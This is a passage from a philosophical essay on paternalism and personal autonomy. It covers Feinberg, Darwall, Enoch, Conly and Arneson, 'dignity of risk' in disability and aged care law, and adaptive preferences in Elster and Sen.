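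The prices also don't show whether people are better off for having the choice. A woman who pays 65 points to choose would rather do that than hand over the choice, but nobody has asked how she would have felt if someone had simply given her lottery A. She may pay because handing over a choice feels to her like a failure of nerve, a feeling she would not have had if she had never had the choice. Freundt and colleagues accept that she might have been better off without it. Similarly, a dinner guest may accept an invitation but wish she had never received it.

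In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky found in experiments on social preferences that standard methods of inferring welfare from choices go wrong because people's preferences depend on the options in front of them. They also found that reported happiness and satisfaction don't capture everything that matters to welfare, so a questionnaire can't simply replace measures of willingness to pay. This matters for Ben because the experiments measure what people would pay to keep a choice they have, and he never had the choice between buying insurance and leaving it to someone else.

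Hurka thinks agency is good whether or not people want it, so the payments matter less to his view. He could say that those who pay to delegate are giving up something worth having. A sceptic could equally say that those who pay to choose for themselves are following a habit. Choosing for oneself is usually useful, so people may still prefer it in the rare cases where it isn't, such as a choice between two equally good lotteries.

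One survey gets closer to people's judgements about what is valuable. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira et al. asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options as spectators rather than choose for themselves. The overwhelming majority valued freedom of choice even when it did not lead to a better option. Spectators don't get the feeling of control that comes with choosing, so that feeling can't explain their answers. But most participants also judged how free people were by the number of options they had. By that measure, adding Sen's car with the defective gearbox to someone's options would make them freer. Anyone who thinks the car adds nothing worth having must doubt at least some of these judgements.

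## Whether overriding a worse choice wrongs the chooser

People who would pay to keep a choice presumably mind losing it, but a person can mind a loss without having been wronged. Suppose Martin plans to run a marathon on an injured knee, even though he cares far more about being able to hike for the next twenty years than about any race. The night before, his flatmate switches off his alarm. Martin sleeps through the start, his knee heals, and he goes on hiking. Has the flatmate wronged him?

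Many liberals claim that overriding a competent adult's choice for that adult's own good wrongs them if the choice would have harmed nobody else, even if the choice was bad and they end up better off by their own standards. A competent adult here is someone who can understand the decision and weigh it up, which Martin can do even if he does it badly. Advice doesn't count as overriding, so the flatmate could have argued with Martin without wronging him. Switching off the alarm wouldn't have counted either if Martin had asked him to do it.

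Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, distinguishes a strong right of autonomy, which nothing can outweigh, from a weak one, which other moral reasons sometimes outweigh. Under the weak right, Martin has a complaint against his flatmate, but the flatmate may still have done the right thing if the danger was serious enough.

### Mill on a life of one's own

Martin cannot base a complaint on Mill's belief that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, because on this occasion his flatmate judged better. But Mill has a second argument in *On Liberty*, which starts from the differences between people. According to a Victorian Web commentary, customs may come from too narrow a range of experience or from wrong lessons drawn from it, and they may not fit someone with an unusual character or situation. So each adult has to work out which parts of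 other people's experience apply to them. Mill concludes that if a person has a reasonable amount of sense and experience, their own way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, even if another would be better in itself.

This explains why a son might resent his parents for steering him into a good career he never picked. It explains less in Martin's case, because hiking is his own way of living too, and his flatmate protected it. Mill's second argument is also about what makes a life go well, so if Martin is better off overall, even after counting whatever he lost by not deciding for himself, it gives him no grounds for complaint.

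A related view has the same trouble. *Respect for autonomy* (Kious, 2016) describes the idea that a person's desires and goals determine what is best for her, not just that she knows it better than others do. This would rule out the flatmate imposing his taste for hiking on someone who didn't share it. But Martin's goals favour the knee, so on this view he chose worse by his own standard, and the flatmate did what was best for him.

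### Feinberg on sovereignty

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a different kind of argument in *Harm to Self* (1986), a book about the limits of the criminal law. He thought that people have a right of "personal sovereignty", which is like a country's right to govern its own territory. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Martin's life belongs to Martin and to nobody else.
2. If something belongs to a person in this way, that person is entitled to decide what happens to it, "for better or worse", where other people's interests aren't directly involved.
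3. Martin's decision to run was voluntary enough to count as his.
4. So his flatmate had no right to undo it for Martin's own good.

Whether overriding Martin's choice wrongs him doesn't depend on how well he decides. Likewise, a country doesn't lose its independence by adopting a foolish tax policy, and its neighbours have no right to send in troops to correct the mistake.

The third premise is more complicated. On Feinberg's account, a choice is less voluntary if the person is under pressure, mistaken about an important fact, too upset to think clearly, reasoning badly or being careless. How voluntary it has to be to rule out interference depends on how serious and irreversible the danger is. Someone who shakes white poison over his food because he thinks it is salt hasn't chosen to eat poison, so stopping him doesn't infringe his sovereignty. Philosophers call interference with choices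 that aren't voluntary enough soft paternalism. Interference with choices that are voluntary enough is hard paternalism, the only kind Feinberg objected to.

Arneson thinks the comparison with countries supports a stricter view. Nobody says the United States could stop Mexico from passing laws merely because the Mexican government had relied on false economic theories. If sovereignty protects a country's confused decisions, it is unclear why it shouldn't protect a person's. *The Duty Against Paternalism* accepts the stricter view, arguing that liberals should care about freedom, which children and animals can have too, and that freedom is worth protecting even when a choice is defective.

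### Darwall on the authority to make demands

Stephen Darwall thinks the benefit to Martin of running his own life does not explain why Martin has a complaint. The main example in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (Darwall 2006) is a middle-aged woman who has come back to live with her parents. They know that making her own decisions is important to her well-being, but so is her diet, and they conclude that she would be better off on balance if they pressed her to eat her broccoli.

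Her parents are almost certainly mistaken, but Darwall thinks they would be treating her disrespectfully even if they were right. He holds that free and rational people have the authority to make demands on one another, including, within certain limits, the demand to make their own choices. When an adult makes this demand, it gives other people a reason to comply that doesn't come from the good that complying will do. When she was four, her parents could properly have asked whether she would benefit from their pressure, but by asking it now they are already treating the decision as theirs.

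Darwall distinguishes a person's claim to make their own choice from the value of autonomy as a good outcome. Valuing autonomy as a good outcome seems to let a third party stop one husband from choosing a present so that two others can choose. On Darwall's view, the first husband has a claim on the third party to let him choose, and the third party can't satisfy that claim by helping the others.

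Martin's complaint can still be valid even if Gustafsson's argument against the intrinsic value of freedom of choice is correct, because a person can be entitled to decide something when being able to decide it isn't good in itself.

Darwall's starting point is so close to his conclusion that his argument is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that adults have this authority when they choose badly. His phrase "within certain limits" also leaves open whether the limits exclude Martin's race. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, challenges the common view that respecting a competent adult's will about his own good always means doing what he wants *because* he wants it, and that anything less is objectionable paternalism.

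### Shiffrin and Quong on the insult

Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong locate the wrong in what the interference implies about the person. As Darwall reports Shiffrin's view, the worst feature of paternalism is that someone substitutes their own judgement for another person's, like a trustee, and so fails to respect that person as an equal. Quong ties the wrong more closely to a low opinion of the other person's competence. Their shared argument, applied to Martin, has three steps:

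1. The flatmate switched off the alarm because he trusted his own judgement about the race and didn't trust Martin's.
2. Adults are equals in being able to run their own lives, and the flatmate acted as though Martin couldn't run his.
3. Treating an equal as an inferior wrongs him, even when he gains from it.

This explains why people often resent small interferences so much, and why motives matter. If the flatmate had switched off the alarm because he wanted to sleep in, he would have been selfish, but he wouldn't have implied that Martin couldn't look after himself.

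Enoch rejects views like Quong's, and thinks that many philosophers now tie questions about what we should believe too closely to questions about what is right. The obvious difficulty with such views is that the low opinion may be correct, as with Walker's patients. Martin may himself say that he loses all sense before a race, and his flatmate hardly insults him by agreeing.

One could reply that the insult lies in *acting* on the opinion, since a friend can think Martin is a fool about races and still leave his alarm alone. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why acting on a true opinion is insulting here and not when a driving examiner fails a learner. The natural answer is that the race was Martin's decision, while granting the licence isn't the learner's. If so, Shiffrin and Quong have explained what makes the wrong worse, but they still need something like Feinberg's or Darwall's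 claim to explain why it is a wrong at all.

### Sovereignty and non-alienation

In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), David Enoch distinguishes two things people mean by autonomy. A person has autonomy as sovereignty over a matter if they have the last word on it, and autonomy as non-alienation if their own values or deep commitments determine how it goes. The two usually go together, because people mostly use the last word to get what they care about.

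Overriding a person's choice can make their life fit their commitments better and still violate their sovereignty. Enoch gives an example in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*. He is committed to a diet, for the sake of his health and the people he loves, but he can't resist a fancy dessert. His son, who knows this, takes the dessert away. Enoch's life now fits his commitments better, but if he insists on having the dessert, his son still violates his sovereignty, because Enoch no longer has the final say.

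A set of medical cases in Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, shows the difference more fully. Two patients need a blood transfusion. The first would refuse only out of an anxiety that he doesn't identify with. The second would refuse because she is a Christian Scientist and her faith forbids it. The table lists which kind of autonomy the doctor offends against by giving the transfusion:

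| | Patient is conscious and refuses | Patient is unconscious |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious patient | Sovereignty | Neither |
| Christian Scientist | Sovereignty and non-alienation | Non-alienation |

The bottom right cell concerns someone who isn't refusing the transfusion, even though it violates their deepest commitments. The top left cell concerns someone whose refusal conflicts with what he cares about. Martin is like the anxious patient. His flatmate brought the result into line with Martin's commitments but took away his final say, so any complaint Martin has must be about sovereignty.

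A common defence of paternalism is that the person would have agreed if they had been thinking straight. Enoch argues that such hypothetical consent can sometimes show that an act respects someone's deep commitments, but can't answer a complaint about sovereignty. If the decision was Martin's and he made it, it doesn't matter that he would have decided differently on a calmer evening.

Some cases are borderline. If a composer seems to have written a wrong note in a score, correcting it may respect her authority over the piece. If she is present and says the note is right, people might still correct it out of loyalty to her music, but they can't claim to be respecting her authority.

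In the 2017 article, Enoch leaves open whether sovereignty matters for its own sake or only because it usually goes with non-alienation. If it matters only for the second reason, then in Martin's case, where one is present without the other, he may have no complaint except that his flatmate took a risk in guessing what he really cared about.

### Conly's case for coercion

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Conly argues that autonomy isn't valuable enough to justify what people lose by it. She starts with a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he mistakes it for a sports drink. He won't listen, so she would grab his arm. She thinks it would be gratuitously cruel to let him drink it out of respect for his judgement.

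Feinberg would also stop the man from drinking, because he is mistaken about what is in the glass. But Conly argues that a great many ordinary choices are like this one. Drawing on psychology and behavioural economics, she says that people reason badly in predictable ways, so their choices defeat their own goals. People who smoke, borrow too much or save too little generally want to be healthy and solvent like everyone else, and they mostly know the facts already. Since telling them again does little, she would ban cigarettes, require people to save more and limit how much they can borrow.

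She also denies that there is a clear line between the antifreeze and the cigarettes. Supporters of helmet laws often say that motorcyclists who ride without helmets aren't properly informed. Many of these riders know the risks, so supporters say the riders don't really *appreciate* them. Conly points out that people "sort of know" most of what they know, so whether a choice is informed is a matter of degree. Feinberg's line between voluntary and involuntary choices has the same problem, and his description of involuntary choices is so broad that it covers many choices most people would call voluntary. Conly would instead weigh the benefits of each interference against its drawbacks, including the psychological burden on the people it restricts.

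Her answer to the charge that such laws insult people is close to Scanlon's point about widespread mistakes. She argues that because everyone reasons badly, laws passed by an elected government don't treat one group as wiser than another. She thinks opponents of these laws are the ones who show too little respect, because they leave people to suffer for their mistakes as though those who fail deserved to.

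Conly's case is strong, and it is stronger when a choice is predictably bad by the chooser's own standards. But it better supports the claim that some laws are worth having than the claim that they wrong nobody. Her cost–benefit test counts how much a motorcyclist resents having to wear a helmet but not whether his resentment is justified, which on Darwall's view is the whole question. Some people also value things differently. A seventy-year-old smoker who enjoys every cigarette and doesn't mind losing a few years isn't making a mistake like drinking antifreeze, but a ban would stop him too.

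Her evidence that milder measures fail is also dated. She put the share of American adults who smoked at about 20% and thought that education and high prices could not do enough. The share has since fallen considerably without a ban. This doesn't refute her, since a ban might have worked faster, but it makes coercion look less necessary in her leading example.

Her argument also gives the flatmate little support. She prefers that governments intervene, because individuals interfering with each other would be chaotic and inefficient. Martin and his flatmate remain equals under a law that everyone had a vote on, but not when the flatmate has access to Martin's alarm clock.

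### Arneson's objections

Arneson accepts that autonomy is an important part of a good life but rejects the idea that it always comes first. Every right has trivial instances. My right to my property covers my spare shirt button, which someone might need to take to prevent a disaster. Similarly, an interference may restrict someone's self-determination very slightly and save them from something terrible. Arneson calls insisting on the right even then "fanaticism".

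He also thinks that Feinberg puts too much weight on voluntariness. Feinberg doesn't let people ruin themselves by choices that fall just short of voluntary enough, so he can't say that self-determination always takes priority. But he allows the same ruin when the choice is just voluntary enough, so he can't say that he is protecting their welfare either. A lucky person may also live very well without ever making a careful choice, while an unlucky one may make many careful choices that all end in disaster.

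Feinberg tries to show that sensible laws that look paternalist have other justifications. One example is a law that makes walkers wear bright red in the woods during hunting season. It protects people who never thought about the danger, saves public hospitals money and spares hunters the horror of shooting someone. Arneson removes these reasons one at a time by supposing that everyone knows the danger, that anyone in dull clothing has to buy insurance, and that hunters are too hard-hearted to care. He still thinks the law is obviously good, because its main point was always to keep walkers alive.

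Another of Arneson's cases is a healthy young man who wants to end his life over a disappointment, such as losing a job he wanted to someone else. He isn't mentally ill and knows that he would get over it. Feinberg's principle seems to forbid his friends from stopping him by force. Arneson finds this incredible, and argues that people have a duty not to throw away the chance to make something worthwhile of their lives. Feinberg's defenders can say that no bystander could ever be confident that such a wish was settled, so everyone should always step in. That is surely good advice, but Arneson stipulates that the man's wish is settled, so the example still refutes the strong right.

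His most uncomfortable objection starts from the fact that people differ in how well they choose, mostly through no merit or fault of their own. Good choosers lose a little from paternalist laws, while bad choosers could gain a great deal. Because good choosers tend to have better lives already, opposition to paternalism looks like "an ideology of the good choosers" that protects them at the expense of people who are worse off.

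The weak version of the claim can account for the shirt button, the walkers in red and the young man by saying that the people stopped have a complaint, but their safety outweighs it. It can't so easily account for the point about good and bad choosers, which is a reason to give the complaint less weight in every case. One reply is that people are readiest to take over the decisions of bad choosers, as much in matters where they choose well as in those where they don't. A rule that lets people override bad choices will in practice let them override the choices of anyone they think of as a bad chooser.

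### Small stakes

Enoch's daughter sometimes keeps the salt from him for the sake of his health. He appreciates the gesture. But if he says that it is his body and his life and asks again, and she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, even though nothing important to him is at stake and no deep commitment of his favours salt.

So a complaint can exist without any real loss, but it will be small and easy to outweigh. The seat-belt law that Scanlon's four conditions support imposes about as little on a driver as the daughter does on her father, and it protects the driver from far more. The legal scholar Pope reaches a similar result with seven conditions for justified hard paternalism. One requires strong evidence that the interference aims to prevent significant harm, and another is met when the person has little interest in deciding the matter themselves. Withholding the salt from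 one dinner would probably fail the harm condition.

The example also suggests that it matters whether the person has had the chance to insist. The daughter who holds on to the salt can still hand it over if the person insists, but Martin could not insist because he was asleep when his flatmate interfered.

### Choices that cannot be undone

The danger to Martin's knee would be a better excuse if the damage were permanent. Feinberg can allow for this without giving up his principle, because he requires a choice to be more voluntary when the harm is more serious and irreversible. A man can get a tattoo after a minute's thought, but if he asks someone to amputate a healthy finger, they may reasonably ask him to come back in six months.

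Delaying a choice is often enough to protect the chooser. Enoch describes a man about to step onto an unstable bridge and a bystander who can't warn him because they share no language. The bystander holds him back for ten minutes until an interpreter arrives. The man has at most a slight complaint about the delay, and he can then decide with better information. It would be different if the bystander kept holding him after he understood the danger and said he wanted to cross.

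But interference can be irreversible too. Martin can enter next year's marathon, but a woman whose brother hides a job offer from abroad until it expires may never get another. Even if he was right that she would have been unhappy there, she has permanently lost the chance to make that decision.

### Interference that the person later welcomes

Suppose Martin thanks his flatmate a month later. It would be odd for anyone else to keep complaining on his behalf, which may seem to show that the flatmate never wronged him.

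For Feinberg, an interference can be paternalist even if the person later approves of it, because what matters is how voluntary the choice was when the person made it. Arneson illustrates this with young people who take up smoking because it suits their image of themselves, although they know that older smokers tend to regret it. On Feinberg's view, the young person has the authority to risk the older one's health, just as someone who takes out a mortgage can bind their older self to repay it. This may seem harsh on the older person, but nobody could make long-term commitments without some authority of this kind.

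Martin may also welcome the result without welcoming what his flatmate did. He can be delighted about his knee and still tell his flatmate never to touch the alarm again. If he says he forgives his flatmate, that suggests the flatmate wronged him.

A further problem with relying on later thanks is that the interference can help to produce them. A woman whose parents stop her from going to drama school may become a contented solicitor and tell them at forty that they were right. If she had gone, she might have become a contented actor and been just as sure that they were wrong.

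Later approval is better evidence about non-alienation. If Martin still thinks, long after the excitement has gone, that he would rather have his knee than the race, then his flatmate probably read his commitments correctly. It would have helped the flatmate more if Martin had said so beforehand. Before next year's race, Martin could ask him to switch off the alarm if the knee is bad. The flatmate would then be carrying out Martin's own decision.

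## Dignity of risk in the care of disabled and older people

"Dignity of risk" is the idea that letting people take reasonable risks is part of treating them with dignity. It began in services for people with intellectual disabilities and later spread to the care of older people. Martin can tell his flatmate never to touch the alarm clock again, or move out. People who need help to wash, eat or leave the building can't easily do either, and their carers have many more chances to overrule them for their own good.

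### Nirje's clubs

In the 1960s Bengt Nirje headed the Swedish Association for Retarded Children. ("Retarded" was then the usual word for people with intellectual disabilities, many of whom now find it insulting.) In *Bengt Nirje on Normalization* (1993), an interview for the Minnesota Governor's Council on Developmental Disabilities, he says he started his first club in 1965. The clubs' members were college students and young people with intellectual disabilities. According to Green Mountain Self-Advocates' *The Origin of the Self-Advocacy Movement* (2025), the students supported the disabled members but let them make their own decisions, which many people then thought they couldn't do. Nirje explained, "To be allowed to be human means to be allowed to fail."

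Robert Perske, an American who visited Sweden, described how the clubs worked. To become a full member, a disabled person had to learn to travel alone from home to the clubroom in the centre of Stockholm. A group might go to an event in an unfamiliar part of the city, and afterwards each member had to get home alone, asking strangers the way and finding the right bus. At an amusement area, the leaders might be "called away" and leave the members to entertain themselves.

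The clubs led to a national meeting of twenty people in 1968 and a larger one in 1970. Nirje recalled that some people were very upset and protested that the participants couldn't think. The self-advocacy movement, in which people with intellectual disabilities speak for themselves, traces its origins to these clubs.

### What Perske argued against

Perske ran an association for disabled children in Omaha. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972), he accepted that the impulse to protect people can be helpful at the right time, but he objected to overprotection, by which he meant acting on that impulse so constantly that a person never faces an ordinary risk.

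Perske found overprotection in housing, work and love. Some local governments demanded an outside fire escape and special wiring when a small group of disabled people moved into a two-storey house, but a staff member could move his own family of the same size into the same house without either. Institutions kept men and women apart, sometimes for life. Perske thought it dehumanising to redesign a task for a disabled worker who could do it just as safely on the ordinary machine. He described a 19-year-old in Örebro with Down's syndrome who worked a punch press that could have crushed his hand. According to the University of Oregon's introduction to Perske's essay, he went further than many of his peers by extending the case for integration beyond housing, recreation and jobs to risk.

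Perske's standard is the amount of risk that other people run. This works well for the house but less well for the punch press. If non-disabled workers in a factory keep losing fingers, letting disabled people work there treats them equally but exposes them to the same danger, and it would be better to put guards on everyone's machines.

### Three claims in one phrase

Perske's essay contains three claims that people often run together. They have different grounds, and each can fail while the others hold.

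| Claim | What supports it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks helps people grow | Instrumental value: practice now brings better results later | The person won't learn from the risk, or could learn as much in safety |
| Sheltering people demeans them | Symbolic value: others may take the risk and they may not | Everyone faces the same restriction |
| People have a right to err | Sovereignty, which is a claim on others and not one of Scanlon's three values | The decision isn't theirs alone, or they can't make it |

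Nirje's outings show how the claims can conflict. Leaders who pretended to be called away gave the members practice and treated them as capable of coping. But the members hadn't chosen to be left alone, and someone who preferred company had as much right to choose that. The claim about growth can justify pushing risks on people, but the right to err protects only the risks they want to take.

It also matters who argues for dignity of risk. In *Dignity of Risk*, by James Meadours and Bill Gaventa, Meadours, a self-advocate, describes how one night in 1992, while watching the Super Bowl with friends from church, he decided to leave his group home. Gaventa interprets the move as a chance to build an identity and learn from successes and mistakes. That may be true, but Meadours's own reason was that he wanted his own place so that he could do more of what he liked, as most people do when they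 leave home.

Self-advocates tend to claim the right to take risks without promising to learn from them. *Nothing about me without me*, also from the Minnesota council, reprints principles by a committee from seven countries. The committee wrote that disabled people must be allowed to take risks and make their own mistakes, and that it must be up to them to ask for help from people they trust.

### What happens when carers loosen their grip

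The claim about growth most needs evidence, and campaigners support it mainly with stories. In Perske's best one, a ten-year-old boy, Billy, wandered away from an American institution in freezing weather. Two disabled teenagers, Ray and Elmer, asked to join the search, waited while a member of staff sought approval, and then found him. Staff began to take more notice of the 75 other teenagers living there with similar disabilities. Perske thought these teenagers might have searched more effectively than the staff if the institution had let them take ordinary risks before.

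He reports that foremen in Sweden and Denmark expected disabled workers to be safe, and that they mostly were. But he gives no accident figures and doesn't compare these workshops with others. He had also gone there to study reforms he admired. Meadours's story has a similar limitation, since people whose moves ended badly are less likely to write about them. These accounts are good evidence that some people could do much more than their carers believed, but they don't show how many were hurt or how much the others gained.

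The Minnesota council adds an explanation of why carers underestimate people. Parents and professionals feared that disabled people would fail, so they gave them no chance to learn to make decisions. If this is right, protection helps to cause the incompetence that seems to justify it. If a man chooses badly after others have chosen for him for twenty years, that shows little about how he would choose with practice. It seems very plausible that practice would help, but this is still a hypothesis. To test it, a care home would have to compare its residents' new skills, injuries and hospital admissions with those of similar residents under stricter rules.

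The claims about standing and rights do not depend on such figures, but carers still need them, because someone deciding whether to take a risk ought to know how big it is.

### How the law states the idea

Section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, requires carers to assume that a person has capacity, meaning the ability to make the decision in question, unless someone establishes that he lacks it. They must take all practicable steps to help him decide before treating him as unable to, and they may not treat him as unable "merely because he makes an unwise decision". If he does lack capacity, whoever decides for him must act in his best interests and consider whether a less restrictive way would work as well.

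Taken literally, the "unwise decision" principle is about evidence. It stops carers from arguing that a man must lack capacity because no reasonable person would refuse a stairlift. The word "merely" still lets them treat an odd decision as a reason to check that he understands it. The principle protects a right to make mistakes because the Act gives carers no power to decide for him unless they can show that he lacks capacity.

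Article 12 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to give them access to any support they need to use it. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and act on them, for example by signing a lease. The article does not mention unwise decisions, but the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which oversees the convention, interpreted it in *General comment No. 1* (2014), which holds that safeguards against undue influence must respect "the right to take risks and make mistakes".

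The Committee goes further than English law. It rejects tests of whether a person can understand and weigh information, because it thinks officials apply them in a discriminatory way and can't accurately assess the inner workings of someone's mind. It also wants states to stop deciding for disabled adults on the basis of their best interests. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, it says others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences. Theresia Degener, a member of the Committee, said in UN News' *Respect right of persons with disabilities to make their own choices* (2014) that disabled people have the freedom to choose "no matter how much support they need".

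Australia's Aged Care Act 2024, in force since November 2025, comes closest to Perske's phrase. Section 23 gives people who use government-funded aged care a right to "take personal risks", including for the sake of their quality of life, social participation and sexual relationships. It also gives them rights to safe care and to freedom from neglect. The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission's *Statement of Rights* prints the section in full.

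Nobody can enforce the statement of rights in court, as the law firm Cowell Clarke explains in *Protection of human rights under the new Aged Care Act 2024*. Care providers must act compatibly with it as a condition of their registration, and residents can complain to a commissioner if they don't. The Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) also provides for registered supporters, who can pass on a person's wishes and must help only as far as necessary. But guardians can still decide for the person, a practice the Committee wants to end.

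### A resident who wants ordinary food

Joan is 84 and lives in an English care home. Since her stroke she sometimes coughs when she swallows, and a speech therapist has advised puréed food. Joan cooked in a pub for thirty years and hates purée. She wants toast, roast potatoes and whatever the others at her table are having. She understands that this food could choke her, or get into her lungs and cause pneumonia.

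Suppose, with invented figures, that ordinary food would raise Joan's chance of dying within a year from 20% to 25%. The therapist knows more about these risks than Joan does. But Joan is the better judge of whether about a thousand enjoyable meals are worth the extra five percentage points, because that depends on how much she minds purée and how much she wants another year. The food also matters to her as a cook, and eating purée sets her apart from the others at the table. These reasons for letting her choose don't depend on her growing from the experience, which she probably won't.

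The staff have claims too, since they would have to serve Joan the toast and try to clear her airway if she choked, and they may fear that her family or an inspector will blame them. Their distress doesn't entitle them to make her eat purée, but they can ask for training, a written record of what she decided and why, and a colleague to take over if one of them can't face serving her.

The rule that patients may refuse a treatment but not demand one gives the manager only a weak reason to deny Joan toast when she refuses purée. Toast isn't a special treatment, since the home gives it to everyone else, and Joan can't go to the shop for her own. If the home refuses, she must choose between purée and hunger.

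Joan's daughter begs the manager to keep her mother safe. She will have to live with the grief if Joan dies, so she has good reason to argue with her mother and expect to be heard, but she doesn't have the final say. Even if Joan has given her power of attorney over health decisions, she can't use it to overrule Joan while Joan can decide for herself.

The home should therefore serve Joan ordinary food. It can also seat her upright, offer her softer dishes and keep a trained carer in the dining room. Joan may turn down the softer dishes, but she has little reason to object to the carer, whose presence takes nothing away from her.

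If Joan could no longer understand the danger, English law would require the staff to act in her best interests, which needn't mean giving her the safest diet. If she spits out purée and reaches for her neighbour's potatoes, soft ordinary food may well be best for her overall. The UN Committee's approach would probably lead to the same meal, because it is based on what she wants. The two approaches would give different results if Joan insisted on hard toast and the staff thought the danger far too great. English law would let the staff refuse, but the Committee's approach probably would not.

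The Health Care Organizational Ethics blog's *Dignity of Risk* (2011) mentions a disabled young man who greatly enjoys his meals but might choke on them. It asks clinicians and family members how much risk is acceptable, but they ought to ask the young man first.

### Neglect

The phrase "dignity of risk" is convenient for a care home that is short of staff. If Joan chooses to eat toast, a manager can save the cost of a carer by leaving her to eat it alone in her room and calling this respect for her choices, even though she didn't choose to have nobody near her.

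Perske asked only for a "fair and prudent" share of risk, suited to what each person could do. The foreman of one Swedish workshop let deaf workers use heavy lathes. They couldn't hear when a machine was about to break, so he reduced the risk by teaching them to watch for the signs. Carers who rely on dignity of risk should be able to show that the person wanted the risk, knew about it, and could have had help to avoid it. They can't show any of this if a resident falls because nobody answered her bell.

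### Capacity in degrees

Two residents may differ only slightly in how well they understand the risk of choking. If only one is judged to have capacity under English law, she may eat what she likes against all advice, while staff decide for the other. A small difference in understanding then leads to a large difference in treatment, and an assessor on another day might have judged the two the other way round. The law reduces this problem by requiring that capacity be assessed separately for each decision and that people be helped to decide before they are judged unable to. Staff can reduce it further by giving great weight to what the second resident wants.

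The Committee avoids drawing a line between people who have capacity and people who lack it by varying the amount of support. But some people can't form a view about a risk even with excellent support. A man with advanced dementia who pours washing-up liquid into his tea only wants tea, so he isn't exercising a right to make mistakes. The Committee can say that taking the cup away respects his will. That is harder to say of stopping a man who clearly wants to walk home along a motorway to a house sold years ago. Someone has to stop him, and it seems more honest to admit that they are overruling him than to call it support. The Committee's suspicion of capacity tests is still a good reason for carers to test seldom and, as Walker also urges, not to single out older people when they do.

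### Risks that others bear

Joan's toast is mainly a risk to her, whereas a resident who smokes in bed endangers everyone on the corridor. The home can stop him without judging his competence, just as it would stop a visiting doctor. The Australian right covers "personal" risks, presumably to exclude cases like his.

Few risks affect only the person who takes them, though. If Joan chokes, the other people at her table will see it, and a carer may blame himself for years. But if other people's distress were enough to forbid a risk, those who cared most about Joan would have the most power to restrict her, and a woman with no friends or family would be freer than one with a devoted daughter. Their distress is a reason for Joan to listen to them, and perhaps to choose the softer potatoes when her grandchildren come to lunch.

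## Whether choices formed under constraint carry authority

Nobody doubts that Joan really wants her toast, because she has eaten ordinary food all her life. But a man who has lived in an institution since he was six may tell a visitor that he doesn't want to go out alone when the staff have never let him. If he has learned to want only what he could have, asking him what he wants gives his carers little guidance.

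Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person forms or changes it in response to having few or bad options. The term comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and tells himself they are sour. Elster, a social theorist, used the fable to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge arrangements by how far people get what they want. If someone fences off the vineyard, such a utilitarian has to say the fox loses nothing, since the fox already thinks the grapes are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he believes he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify the fence.

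### What the fox did

People can stop pursuing something for many reasons, most of which don't involve adaptive preferences. Enoch thinks a preference is adaptive only if the person has convinced themselves that they wouldn't want the thing even if they could get it.

| What the fox does | Would he eat the grapes if someone handed them to him? | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tells himself they are sour | No | His preference has adapted |
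| Admits they are sweet and eats something duller | Yes | He took the best of his options |
| Finds out that the climb could break his leg | Yes | He learned what they would cost him |
| Finds mould on them | No | He learned something about the grapes |
| Trains himself to prefer the berries he can reach | Perhaps not | He planned his own character |

Many supposed examples of adaptive preferences involve no change in preference. Enoch describes a teenager who would most like to be a composer, finds that she lacks the talent, and becomes a philosopher. If she always ranked philosophy second and law third, none of her preferences has changed. Her preference has adapted only if she now believes she would choose philosophy even if she could write great music.

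"Character planning" is Elster's name for deliberately shaping one's wants to fit one's possibilities, and he thinks it is good for a person's autonomy. But it is hard to say exactly how the planner differs from the fox. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three answers in Elster's book and rejects them all:

1. Something merely causes the fox's change, while the planner brings hers about. But her planning has causes too.
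2. The fox's change is unconscious. But people also come to want food and sleep without consciously planning to, and nobody finds those wants suspect.
3. The planner's wants about her own wants guide the change. But the philosopher Marilyn Friedman describes a wife who wants to have only obedient desires, and who therefore unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. She meets this condition, but she seems more like the fox.

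Colburn's own answer is that a preference is suspect when the person can't hold it while being aware of what explains it. The fox couldn't go on thinking the grapes sour if he saw that he thought so because he couldn't reach them, whereas a hungry man can learn what causes hunger and still want to eat. Luc Bovens, in *Sour Grapes and Character Planning* (1992), argues instead that the difference is coherence. The character planner ends up with a coherent set of preferences, but the fox doesn't, since he presumably still likes sweet fruit and would eat grapes just like these from a lower vine.

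### Contented and badly off

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are concerned with poor people who don't complain. Jessica Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) retells Sen's best-known example, figures on how Indian widows and widowers rated their own health in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. More of the widows were malnourished, but only 2.5% called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of the widowers. In a town with 200 of each, that would be 5 widows and 97 widowers. A government that spent its health budget in proportion to these complaints would have given about 95% of the money to the men.

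Sen argues that the women had got used to eating less and being in worse health, and expected nothing better. He concludes that people's satisfaction is poor evidence of how well they are doing. He and Nussbaum propose looking instead at people's capabilities, meaning their real opportunities, such as the opportunity to be well nourished. Nussbaum lists the capabilities she considers central to a flourishing life, and holds that people are entitled to them even if they are satisfied without them.

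The figures are good evidence that a government shouldn't rely on what people say about their own health, but weaker evidence that the widows' preferences had changed. A widow might have kept the word "ill" for something worse than hunger, or learned that complaining got her nothing, and still have eaten a good dinner if offered one. Enoch mentions similar evidence about patients with a permanent colostomy, whose feelings adapt so that they are happier than they had expected to be, but who would still prefer a life without one.

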